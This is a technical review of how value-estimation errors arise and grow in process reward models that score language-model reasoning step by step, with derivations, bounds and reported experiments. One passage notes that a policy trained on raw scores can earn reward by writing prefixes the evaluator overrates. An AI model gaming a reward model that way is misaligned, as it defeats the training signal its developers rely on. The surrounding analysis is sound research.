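# How Value Errors in Process Reward Models Grow Over Long Reasoning Chains

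## Partial solutions, their value, and the two ways of learning it

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's reasoning step by step, before the answer is written. Its input is a *prefix*, or partial solution, which consists of a problem and the reasoning steps written so far. Its output is a number for how good that prefix is. Outcome reward models, which are older, judge only the final answer. Much of the research concerns mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer against a key, though *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also covers code, robotics and software agents.

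The simplest use is ranking. A language model writes many complete solutions to one problem, and the user keeps the one with the best score, a procedure called best-of-N. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) drew 1,860 solutions per problem from a fine-tuned GPT-4 and ranked them by the product of their step scores, which picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. Scores can also guide a solution as it is being written. The model proposes several next steps, and the search continues only from the prefixes that score highest. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, used this method to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate at Game of 24, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined by arithmetic to make 24, from 11% to 78.7%. The third use is reinforcement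 learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned reward. Checking the final answer gives one reward per solution, while a process reward model gives one per step. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, combine the two in a weighted sum.

### Valid steps and promising prefixes

The name "process reward model" covers two quantities, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote. One is the validity of a step, which depends only on the text written so far. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels from people who marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes instead of steps, and counts a prefix as bad if it contains any error. Once one prefix is bad, every longer one is too, so the task becomes finding the first error.

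The other quantity is *value*, the probability that a language model continuing from the prefix will reach a correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines its process reward this way. Value depends on what the model would write next, and it can rise and fall many times in one solution. A valid step may lower it by leading to an approach the model rarely completes correctly, while a wrong step may lower it only slightly if the model usually notices the error and goes back.

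*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on value labels, made by finishing each prefix several times and checking the answers, with one trained on human validity labels. The value-label model was slightly better at picking the best of eight solutions, with 65.9% accuracy against 64.9%, but it scored 40.1 against 56.5 on ProcessBench, a test of locating the first wrong step. The best-of-eight difference is weak evidence, because it is only one point and plain majority voting did better than either model, at 66.2%. The ProcessBench difference is better supported. The team also had a language model judge the validity of steps in the same 860,000 solutions used for the value labels, and a model trained on those judgments scored 46.5, so changing the labels affected the score even when the solutions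 stayed the same.

Training on final answers also does not automatically produce a value estimate. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for predicting whether a solution ends correctly, but the aim is to improve the judgements of step validity that the model writes before making its prediction. From here on, an *evaluator* is a model whose score estimates value, and "errors" means errors in that estimate.

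### Reasoning as a decision process

The notation comes from reinforcement learning. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, and Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, both describe step-by-step reasoning as a deterministic decision process. The state $s_t$ is the prefix after $t$ steps, so $s_0$ is the problem alone. An action is the next reasoning step, which is appended to the prefix. The only randomness is in which step the language model writes. A complete solution has $H$ steps, and $H$ is called the *horizon*. In Sun and colleagues' version, the only reward is an undiscounted result $R$ at the end, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

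A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next step. The policy assumed to finish the solution is the *completing policy*, and the value of a prefix is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\Pr(R=1\mid s,\pi).$$

In general reinforcement learning, value means expected total reward. Yu and colleagues point out that the total here is either 0 or 1, so its expectation is the probability of a correct answer.

Before the completing policy can finish from $s$ it has to write some next step $a$. Its chance of success is therefore the chance of success after each possible step, weighted by the probability of writing that step:

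$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,V^{\pi}(s+a),$$

where $s+a$ is the prefix with the step appended. If a model has a 0.7 chance of writing a step that leaves it at value 0.6, and a 0.3 chance of one that leaves it at 0.2, the present value is 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48. This is the Bellman equation for the process. It implies that value does not drift: single steps push it up or down, but the average change over the policy's own next steps is zero.

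The equation also shows that a process reward model that estimates the chance of success is, strictly, a value model. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reserves "reward model" for a model that predicts a step's immediate reward, and criticizes the literature for blurring this with value. In the process above, every step but the last has an immediate reward of zero, so a model that predicted those rewards would be useless.

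### A chain in which one mistake is fatal

Suppose a solution has $H$ steps, the completing policy gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently, and a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The value is then $0.9^{H-t}$ after $t$ right steps and 0 after any wrong step. The value at the start falls from about 0.35 for $H=10$ to about 0.00003 for $H=100$.

The Bellman equation holds because the next step is right with probability 0.9, which multiplies the value by 1/0.9, and wrong with probability 0.1, which reduces it to zero, so the expected value stays the same. Li and Li prove a looser version of this pattern for an idealised optimal policy, in which values rise over a run of correct steps and fall over a run of wrong ones. They assume that such a policy rarely goes wrong from a correct prefix and is more likely to succeed from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

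*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) uses a chain of the same kind, with 100 steps and 99% accuracy per step. On average 99 of the steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only 0.37. In such chains, a prefix that contains an error is invalid and has zero value. Error-free prefixes are all equally valid, but their value depends on how many steps remain.

In real solutions, models sometimes recover from mistakes and steps differ in difficulty, so value need not fall exactly exponentially with length.

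### Value belongs to a prefix and a policy together

A partial solution's value is defined only relative to the policy that will complete it. In the 100-step chain, replacing the completing policy with one that gets each step right with probability 0.99 raises the starting value from 0.00003 to 0.37, a factor of nearly 14,000, even though the problem and the prefix are the same.

This matters because an evaluator learns from solutions that some particular model wrote, the *data-collecting policy* $\mu$, and its user may want to score a different one. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score $f(s)$ accordingly:

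$$f(s)-V^{\pi}(s)=\bigl(f(s)-V^{\mu}(s)\bigr)+\bigl(V^{\mu}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\bigr).$$

The first bracket is ordinary fitting error, which better training can reduce. The second does not contain $f$, so an evaluator that has learned $V^{\mu}$ perfectly still has all of this error, and training on more solutions from $\mu$ will not reduce it. In the 100-step chain, a perfect evaluator for the 0.99 policy gives a value that is 0.37 too high when the 0.9 policy takes over. Qiao and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models. They had a small 2-billion-parameter model finish each prefix sixteen times and compared its success rate with the evaluator's score. The scores were too high on average, and more so on an unfamiliar set of problems.

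### Two training targets

Suppose the same policy wrote the data and will finish the solutions, so that $\mu=\pi$. A developer has a set of complete solutions and knows how each one ended. The developer must decide what the evaluator's score for an intermediate prefix should be trained to match.

*Outcome regression*, also called Monte Carlo regression, uses the final result as the target for every prefix of the solution:

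$$L_{\text{outcome}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl(f(s_t)-R\bigr)^2.$$

The idea dates back at least to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), whose verifier predicts after every token (the word fragments that language models read and write) whether the finished solution will be correct. The paper describes this as a value function. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome model the same way, with the same target at every token of a solution, but used only the score at the last token.

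The alternative is the *one-step target*, which is the evaluator's own score of the next prefix. Reinforcement learning calls this bootstrapping, or temporal-difference learning:

$$L_{\text{one-step}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl(f(s_t)-\bar f(s_{t+1})\bigr)^2,\qquad \bar f(s_H)=R.$$

The bar marks a frozen copy. Training treats the target as a fixed number and moves only $f(s_t)$ towards it. The true result enters only at the end of the chain, so it affects the scores of earlier prefixes through the scores in between. Zhang, Cai and colleagues train a process reward model with targets of this family. They also add rewards for intermediate steps based on correctness and length, so their model's ideal score is not $V$ as defined here.

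With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every prefix its own score, both losses lead to the true value. The number with the smallest average squared distance to a random quantity is the mean of that quantity, so

- outcome regression gives $f(s_t)=\mathbb{E}(R\mid s_t)=V(s_t)$;
- the one-step target gives $f(s_{H-1})=\mathbb{E}(R\mid s_{H-1})=V(s_{H-1})$ and then, working backwards, $f(s_t)=\mathbb{E}(V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t)=V(s_t)$ by the Bellman equation.

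Yu and colleagues prove the result for outcome regression, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proves both. Many developers use cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, instead of squared error, but the same mean minimises both losses.

Freezing the target affects which scores the model learns. Nikulkov shows that if training can adjust both scores in each squared difference, the optimum for a prefix lies halfway between the score before it and the expected score after it. In the example chain with $H=2$, the starting value is 0.81, and the true value after the first step is 0.9 if the step was right and 0 if it was wrong. Minimising over all the scores jointly gives 0.855 and 0.405 instead. The prefix with no chance of success gets 0.405 because the loss also penalises distance from the score before it.

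Neither of the guarantee's two conditions holds in practice. In Yu and colleagues' derivation, the best score for a prefix is the fraction of training solutions passing through it that ended correctly. But a text prefix of any substantial length rarely occurs twice in a data set. For most prefixes, that fraction rests on one solution and equals 0 or 1, so the evaluator has to estimate the score using similar prefixes. The choice of training target then matters. Using the final result as the target is correct on average but noisy. Using the next step's score is usually less noisy, but that score can be wrong, and its error is then passed into the target for the step before. Nikulkov trained reward models for chat responses with both kinds of term in the loss, using each model's own final score in place of a checked answer, and tested whether the intermediate scores were true conditional expectations.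 They were only approximately so, with larger errors on shorter prefixes.

### Three ways for a score to be wrong

The simplest measure of failure is the *value error*, $f(s)-V(s)$. Users need it to be small when the score itself matters, for instance when deciding whether a solution is worth continuing. A related quantity, the *Bellman residual*, is the score of a prefix minus the expected score of the next prefix, or minus the result if the solution is complete. It measures whether neighbouring scores are consistent, and it is used in proofs about bootstrapped evaluators to bound the value error.

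Often the user instead needs the difference between two scores, to judge whether a step helped or which of two candidates is better. Scores can be close to the true values and still get this difference wrong. At the start of the 100-step chain, a right first step raises the value from 0.000027 to 0.000030 and a wrong one lowers it to 0. An evaluator that returned 0 for every early prefix would have a tiny value error but would give both steps the same score. Conversely, an evaluator whose scores were all 0.2 too high would still give exact differences.

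*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a judge that scores the unfinished work of coding agents against a rubric. Over 500 software tasks, its mean score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, even though both scores covered the same runs, with the same final outcomes. The paper concludes that the judge is suitable for comparing prefixes of equal length, because the drift they share cancels out, but not for comparing steps within one run, where the drift looks like progress.

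There is also a theoretical reason to use differences. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the *advantage* of a step, the value after it minus the value before it, can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas rewarding the value after each step can lead to worse policies. In the deterministic process above, this is because the advantages over a whole solution telescope to $R-V(s_0)$. For a given problem, a policy can change only $R$, so maximizing the sum of advantages is equivalent to maximizing $R$, which is not generally true of a sum of raw values.

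How much harm an error does depends on how the score is used. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards each step with the change in *estimated* score, and the checked result replaces the final estimate. The rewards still sum to $R-f(s_0)$, so errors at the prefixes in between cancel and the best policy stays the same. This is a special case of an older theorem about reward shaping, on which Li and Li also rely. If training uses the raw scores as rewards, the errors no longer cancel, and a model can earn reward by writing prefixes that the evaluator overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of policies exploiting process reward models in this way. In guided generation, a search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to favour prefixes whose scores are too high by accident, and it makes that choice up to $H$ times over a long solution.

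## Error in evaluators trained on final outcomes

Outcome regression trains an evaluator to predict, from each prefix, whether the solution containing it ended correctly. If the policy that wrote the training solutions also completes the prefixes, the evaluator's error has two sources. First, outcomes are random, so a finite sample of them misrepresents the true values. Second, the evaluator may be unable to represent the true values, however much data it gets. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this split for value functions learned from complete runs, and calls them estimation error and approximation error.

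The training loss contains a third quantity, which is not an error of the evaluator at all. Given a prefix, the result $R$ is 1 with probability $V(s_t)$ and 0 otherwise, so it differs from the value by noise that averages to zero. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(s_t)-R\bigr)^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(s_t)-V(s_t)\bigr)^2+\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_t)(1-V(s_t))\bigr].$$

The last term does not depend on $f$. If every prefix had value 0.5, a perfect evaluator would still have a loss of 0.25. A developer can therefore use the loss on held-out solutions to tell which of two evaluators has the smaller value error, but not how large either error is.

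### A bound without the horizon

Let $F$ be the set of scoring functions that training can choose from, and suppose for now that it is finite and contains the true value function. The quantity to bound is the squared value error, averaged over the positions in a solution:

$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(s_t)-V(s_t)\bigr)^2.$$

For one solution, let $X(f)$ be the average loss of $f$ over its prefixes minus the average loss of the true values:

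$$X(f)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl(f(s_t)-V(s_t)\bigr)\bigl(f(s_t)+V(s_t)-2R\bigr).$$

By the previous equation, the mean of $X(f)$ is $\mathcal{E}(f)$. The second factor lies between −2 and 2, so the variance of $X(f)$ is at most $4\mathcal{E}(f)$. The loss difference therefore varies little when $f$ is close to the truth, which makes it easier to distinguish $f$ from the truth.

Bernstein's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, and the limit is tighter when their variance is small. Applying it to every function in $F$ at once gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

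$$\mathcal{E}(f)\le \bar X_n(f)+\sqrt{\frac{8\,\mathcal{E}(f)\,L}{n}}+\frac{4L}{3n},\qquad L=\log\frac{|F|}{\delta},$$

where $\bar X_n(f)$ is the average over the $n$ training solutions. The trained evaluator $\hat f$ has the lowest training loss in $F$, and $F$ contains $V$, so $\bar X_n(\hat f)\le 0$. Solving the remaining inequality for the error gives

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f)\le \frac{11\,\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

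The constant is unimportant. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) uses a bound of this form with a constant of 8, for regression on independent training pairs. That bound also includes a factor of $V_{\max}^2$, the square of the largest possible value. In a task with a reward of up to 1 at every step, this factor would be $H^2$. Here the total reward for a solution is at most 1, however long the solution is, so the factor is 1 and the horizon $H$ drops out.

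If $F$ does not contain the true value function, the bound gains a term for the error of the best function in $F$. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) gives a version for least squares in which the squared error is at most $(1+\lambda)$ times that of the best function, plus an estimation term proportional to $1/(m\lambda^2)$ for $m$ examples and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. More data shrinks only the estimation term. The best function's error can still grow with the horizon, because the values of long solutions may be harder to represent.

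For a large neural network, the bound gives the trend in error but not a usable number. With seven billion 16-bit parameters, $\log|F|$ is about 80 billion, far more than any realistic number of training solutions. In practice, finer measures of complexity replace $|F|$, but the dependence on $n$ is the same. The bound also applies only to value estimates, not to policies trained with them. For policies, Jia and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning from final outcomes needs more data than learning from step-by-step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon. Their proof requires that the data cover the relevant solutions.

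### One result per solution

A set of $n$ solutions with $H$ steps each gives $nH$ training pairs but only $n$ independent results, because all $H$ pairs from a solution share one result. For example, 1,000 solutions of 100 steps each give 100,000 pairs and 1,000 independent results. The denominator therefore should not be $nH$.

In an extreme case, all $n$ solutions are for one problem and the evaluator can only give every prefix the same score. The trained score is then the fraction of solutions that ended correctly. Its variance is $V(s_0)(1-V(s_0))/n$, which does not depend on the number of steps in each solution.

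With a more flexible evaluator, the noise differs between two positions in a solution, since the value may have changed in between, but it is strongly correlated. In the chain where one mistake is fatal, with ten steps and 90% accuracy per step, the correlation between the noise at the start and the noise after five steps is 0.79. Extra positions show the evaluator more kinds of prefix, which can help it represent how values change, but they do not add final results.

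The bound assumes that each solution, along with the problem it answers, is drawn independently. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) builds 101,000 training samples from 7,500 problems. For predicting values on new problems, the number of independent draws is therefore closer to 7,500.

### What the average hides

The bound limits the average squared error over positions, but the squared error at a single position can be up to $H$ times that average if the error is concentrated there. Training a separate evaluator for each position would avoid this, since each would have its own $n$ independent pairs, but developers normally use one model for all positions.

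The average also weights prefixes by how often the data-collecting policy writes them. If the average squared error is 0.001, prefixes that make up 1% of the data can have a squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3. These prefixes matter little when the evaluator scores ordinary solutions from the same policy, but they matter more when a search selects for high scores or when another model wrote the data.

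Even on typical prefixes, an evaluator with a small squared error may fail to tell good ones from bad ones. In the 100-step chain with 90% accuracy per step, about one solution in 38,000 is correct. A set of 10,000 solutions has a 77% chance of containing no correct one, and outcome regression would then train the evaluator to return 0 for every prefix. Its average squared error would be only 0.0000024, which is excellent by the standard of the bound. But it would give a correct prefix one step from the end, with a true value of 0.9, the same score as a prefix with no chance of success.

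The problem is worse for methods that use relative changes. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains an evaluator by outcome regression with squared error. It then computes the relative change in score from each step to the next, and labels a step as the first error if the score falls by more than a threshold. When the true value is 0.001, an absolute error of 0.001, which the regression bound does not rule out, can double the score or reduce it to zero.

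### Labels from several rollouts

A developer can reduce label noise by sampling more completions, called *rollouts*, for each prefix. The completing policy generates $K$ rollouts, and the label is the fraction that reach the correct answer. Ordinary outcome regression is the case $K=1$, where the one rollout is the rest of the training solution. Sampling fresh rollouts at each position also keeps the labels within a solution from all depending on one ending.

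The number of successful rollouts follows a binomial distribution, so the label is correct on average and has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}.$$

At $V=0.5$ and $K=8$, the standard error is 0.18, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Sun and colleagues point out that $K$ rollouts are also limited to $K+1$ different labels. With eight rollouts, the closest labels to a true value of 0.55 are 0.5 and 0.625.

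Rollouts take considerable compute. As Ding and colleagues note, eight rollouts for each step of a ten-step solution make 80 rollouts. Rollouts from later prefixes are shorter, so if every solution has ten steps, the 80 rollouts contain about 360 steps of text, equivalent to 36 complete solutions. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between precise labels on few solutions and noisy labels on many. Precise labels help less when the evaluator's main weakness is unfamiliar problems.

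### Good if any rollout succeeds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) considered two rules for labelling a step from its rollouts in *Math-Shepherd*, an influential early method. The soft rule uses the fraction of rollouts that succeed, while the hard rule gives a yes-or-no label, calling a step good if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer. They trained their evaluators with eight rollouts and chose the hard rule mainly because a standard language-modelling pipeline could then predict one of two special tokens.

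As an estimate of value, the hard label is biased upwards. The probability that at least one of $K$ rollouts succeeds is

$$g(V)=1-(1-V)^K.$$

| True value | Standard deviation of soft label, K = 8 | Marked good, K = 4 | Marked good, K = 8 | Marked good, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
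| 0.9 | 0.11 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A hard label marks a prefix as good if at least one rollout from it succeeds. With eight rollouts, a prefix from which the policy fails 90% of the time therefore gets a good label 57% of the time. More rollouts increase this bias, but they reduce the noise in the soft label, which is the fraction of rollouts that succeed.

With unlimited data, an evaluator trained on hard labels learns $g(V)$ instead of $V$. Since $g$ always increases with $V$, it preserves the ranking of prefixes in theory. In practice, $g$ maps values of 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.996 and almost exactly 1, and a trained model is unlikely to reproduce such a small difference.

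The distortion also makes scores drift. In the earlier Bellman equation example, a prefix had value 0.48, and the next step changed the value to 0.6 with probability 0.7 or to 0.2 with probability 0.3. The hard-label score is 0.995 before the step and averages 0.949 after it, so the expected score falls even though the expected value stays at 0.48.

The rule makes more sense as a label for validity. In a task where any mistake makes the correct answer unreachable, a prefix with a mistake never gets a good label, and more rollouts only help to correctly label valid prefixes that the policy rarely completes successfully. Real completers sometimes recover from mistakes or reach the right answer by luck, so more rollouts also produce more false positives. Wang and colleagues compared the labels with their own manual annotations of 160 steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels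 were 86% accurate at four rollouts and became less accurate with more. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human annotations as rollouts increased, but evaluators trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

### Completers that recover from mistakes

Whether rollout labels are good labels depends on what they are supposed to measure. In the earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a language model's judgements of each step were the better labels for locating the first error, though slightly the worse ones for picking the best of eight solutions, at 65.3% against 65.9%. Their advantage at locating errors depended heavily on difficulty:

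| ProcessBench subset | Rollout labels (F1) | Judged labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 74.0 | 60.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 47.3 | 49.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 |

F1 here combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on rollout labels accepted only 41% of fully correct solutions, against 97% for the model trained on judged labels. This is probably because completers often fail on hard problems even from a valid prefix, so a valid step can get a label that is accurate as an estimate of value but wrong as a measure of validity. The comparison does not completely isolate the labelling method, because the judge was a general 72-billion-parameter model while the completers were mathematical models of 7 and 72 billion parameters.

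The opposite mismatch occurs when the completer is strong. Suppose a solution contains an arithmetic slip, and the completer corrects it in three quarters of its rollouts. The value after the slip is 0.75, so the soft label is usually close to 0.75 and the hard label is almost certainly "good". Zhang and colleagues tested models on 521 solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step. Averaged over four benchmarks, the same 7-billion-parameter model located the error 3.8% of the time when trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels and 38.2% of the time when trained on human labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes part of the noise in rollout labels to completers that reflect on their work and correct it, and adjusts the labels accordingly.

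Ding and colleagues measured both mismatches by having four open models each finish every prefix of 3,400 human-annotated solutions eight times. They then compared the first step with no successful rollout to the first error that people had marked. Labels that came too early were concentrated on problems the completing model rarely solved. For the stronger of two models they examined closely, labels that came too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved. Wrong labels on those easier problems were usually late, often by only a step or two.

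Their remedy is to divide the completer's success rate from a prefix by its success rate on the whole problem, and to cap the result at 1. They apply the new label, $\min(V(s_t)/V(s_0),1)$, near and after the step where rollouts stop succeeding. In the chain where one mistake is fatal, this label is 1 for every correct prefix and 0 for every wrong one, so it measures validity instead of value. With this and related changes, their model's score at locating errors rose from 19.9 to 59.1. The same division would make the labels worse for an evaluator meant to estimate the chance of success, because it removes information about the problem's difficulty.

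Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the data. A model trained on this subset located errors about as well as one trained on all the judged labels. In a separate test, they raised the number of successful rollouts needed to label a step good from one out of eight to higher numbers, and performance fell on both of their measures. This supports the hard rule as a rough test of a step's validity, but the rule is still a biased estimate of the step's value.

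Their results also affect how to score a complete solution. Multiplying the step scores is reasonable if each is the probability that one step is valid, but not if each is a value. A value already includes the chance that every remaining step goes well, so the product counts the same risks repeatedly. Using only the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for models trained on rollout labels, but worse for models trained on human or judged labels.

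### Borrowing rollouts from the next step

As estimates of value, soft rollout labels are unbiased for the policy that produced the rollouts, so all their error is variance. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the success rate over $K$ rollouts has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that uses only those rollouts. Reducing the variance further without adding bias requires other information, such as the rollouts from the next prefix in the same solution, which a training set already contains.

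Their method, ComMCS, labels a prefix with a weighted average of two success rates, its own and the next prefix's. By the Bellman equation, the next prefix's value equals the current value on average, so the combination remains unbiased for any fixed weight $c$. Its variance is

$$c^2\,\frac{V(1-V)}{K}+(1-c)^2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[V'(1-V')]}{K}+\mathrm{Var}(V')\right),$$

where $V'$ is the value after the next step. The last term is the price of borrowing, since the step that the solution happened to take may have raised or lowered the value.

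In the example with value 0.48, eight rollouts give a variance of 0.031. The best weighting, with about two thirds on the current prefix, reduces the variance to 0.021, the same as using twelve rollouts. Equal weights halve the variance if the next step cannot change the value, but including the next prefix barely reduces it if that step can change the value a great deal. In the paper's own simulation, which assumes that next-step values follow a bell curve, the gain was equivalent to using ten rollouts instead of eight.

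$V$ and the spread of $V'$ are unknown in practice, so ComMCS estimates them from the rollouts and the evaluator's current predictions, then searches a list of candidate weights for one that should lower the variance. The proof of unbiasedness covers fixed weights, but a weight that depends on the same rollouts it multiplies can introduce some bias.

Sun and colleagues trained evaluators on 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step, then used the evaluators to choose among solutions to MATH-500 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three random seeds.

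| Base model of the evaluator | Candidates | Squared error on plain labels | Cross-entropy on plain labels | With ComMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 8 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 32 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 128 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 8 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 32 | 28.6 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 128 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 31.8 |

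ComMCS uses the same design as the cross-entropy evaluators, which predict a distribution over possible values, so the last two columns isolate the effect of the new labels. The largest gain was 2.2 points, or 11 problems. With the Qwen model, the new labels had almost no effect in this test, but ComMCS raised accuracy from 56.4% to 57.8% in beam search, where the evaluator guides the solution as it is written. A fixed weight of 0.9 matched the adaptive weights at 32 candidates and did slightly worse at 128.

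The paper concludes that estimation error comes mainly from variance rather than bias. For soft labels, this is true by construction if the completer is the policy of interest. The conclusion does not cover hard labels, evaluators used with a different completer, or values that the model cannot represent. The experiments measured final-answer selection rather than value error, so they cannot show how much of a trained evaluator's error came from noisy labels. The near-zero effect with Qwen is consistent with label noise being a smaller part of the problem there.

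### A value network that got worse along the chain

The most direct measurement of how an outcome-trained evaluator's error changes with position in the chain comes from reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a value network alongside the language model and uses its scores to estimate which tokens led to better results than expected. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) compared such a network with estimates from nine fresh rollouts per prefix. The ground truth was the success rate over 256 rollouts, which has a standard deviation of at most 0.03.

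The network was trained to predict the final result at every position, so this was outcome regression. PPO can also bootstrap when calculating advantages, where a parameter λ controls how much weight the network's own later scores receive. The team searched values from 0.95 to 1.0 and used 1.0, which reduces the advantage to $R-f(s_t)$ and gives later scores no weight. Bootstrapping therefore cannot explain the errors they found.

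For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the network's average error rose as the solution progressed, while the error of the rollout estimates fell. The network often gave high scores to prefixes with almost no chance of success and low scores to promising ones. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps, sampled from one prefix, about as often as random guessing would. Rollout estimates did well on the same test, so at least some of the differences between steps were large enough to detect.

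The falling error of the rollouts follows from the mathematics. Under the policy's own steps,

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(V(s_t)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_t)(1-V(s_t))\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

and the right-hand side is the same at every position. As a solution proceeds, its fate becomes clearer, so values spread out towards 0 and 1 and the noise in each rollout shrinks. Kazemnejad and colleagues similarly explain the fall by later steps being more predictable.

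The same equation implies that the noise in the network's training labels also shrank along the chain, which makes the network's rising error harder to explain. The team hypothesises that early prefixes resemble the training data, so the network can rely on having memorised how those problems usually turn out, while later prefixes are more varied and require it to generalise. This is plausible because the training set-up had the model attempt each problem 64 times.

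The equation also suggests a simpler explanation, that the network may have judged only the problem and ignored the steps. Its error would then grow without any memorising, because true values are more spread out later in a solution. In the ten-step chain with 90% accuracy per step, an evaluator that always returned the starting value would have a squared error of 0 at the start, 0.08 after five steps and 0.19 after nine. Ignoring the steps would also explain why the network could not rank next steps.

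One of the paper's checks does not rule this out. The network's scores explained 70% to 90% of the variation in values, which the team took as evidence of good training. But most steps hardly changed the chance of success, so much of that variation may lie between easy and hard problems. A network could capture it while making little use of the solution's details. Dividing the error at each position by the spread of true values there would help distinguish the two explanations, as would comparing problems seen in training with new ones.

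A third possible explanation is that PPO keeps changing the policy, so the network is always learning values that are slightly out of date. This could add error, but it doesn't by itself clearly explain why the error would be larger at later positions. An evaluator trained on a fixed set of solutions from a fixed policy would not have this problem, so errors in process reward models may differ in size from the network's.

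Replacing the value network with rollouts improved the language model's final accuracy. Each training step took about twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, but they reached PPO's best accuracy on competition problems in two-thirds and one-third of the total time, respectively. These findings are compatible with the regression bound, which guarantees a small average error when there are enough independent results for the complexity of the model being fitted. The bound still allows the error to be concentrated in the later steps, where it makes good continuations hardest to tell from bad ones.

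## Error in evaluators trained on their own next-step predictions

With one-step targets, each score is trained on the next, so checked results affect earlier scores only through the scores in between. An error in a late score can therefore spread back to the first score, and each step along the way can add its own error. Suppose again that the same policy wrote the data and will finish the solutions.

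### How residuals add up

The Bellman residual of a score $f$ at a prefix is

$$b(s_t)=f(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\bigr),\qquad f(s_H)=R.$$

For the true values this difference is zero. Write $\Delta(s)=f(s)-V(s)$ for the value error. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $V$ gives

$$b(s_t)=\Delta(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\bigl(\Delta(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\bigr).$$

The value error at a prefix is therefore the residual there plus the expected value error one step later. Substituting the same equation for the later error, and repeating until the end, where $\Delta(s_H)=0$, gives

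$$\Delta(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl(\sum_{k=t}^{H-1} b(s_k)\Bigm| s_t\Bigr).$$

The value error is the expected sum of the residuals between the prefix and the end of the solution. If no residual is larger than $e$, the error at the start is at most $He$.

The error reaches this limit when all the residuals have the same size and sign. Residuals of opposite signs cancel, either along one solution or between different continuations of the same prefix. With 100 steps and residuals of 0.005, equal signs give a starting error of 0.5. If the signs are random and independent, and each prefix has only one possible next step, the typical starting error is $0.005\sqrt{100}=0.05$. If every prefix has two equally likely next steps, the typical error falls to about 0.007, because the later residuals average out over 2, 4, 8 and more prefixes. Assuming independent signs is optimistic for a neural network, which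 tends to make similar errors on prefixes that share most of their text.

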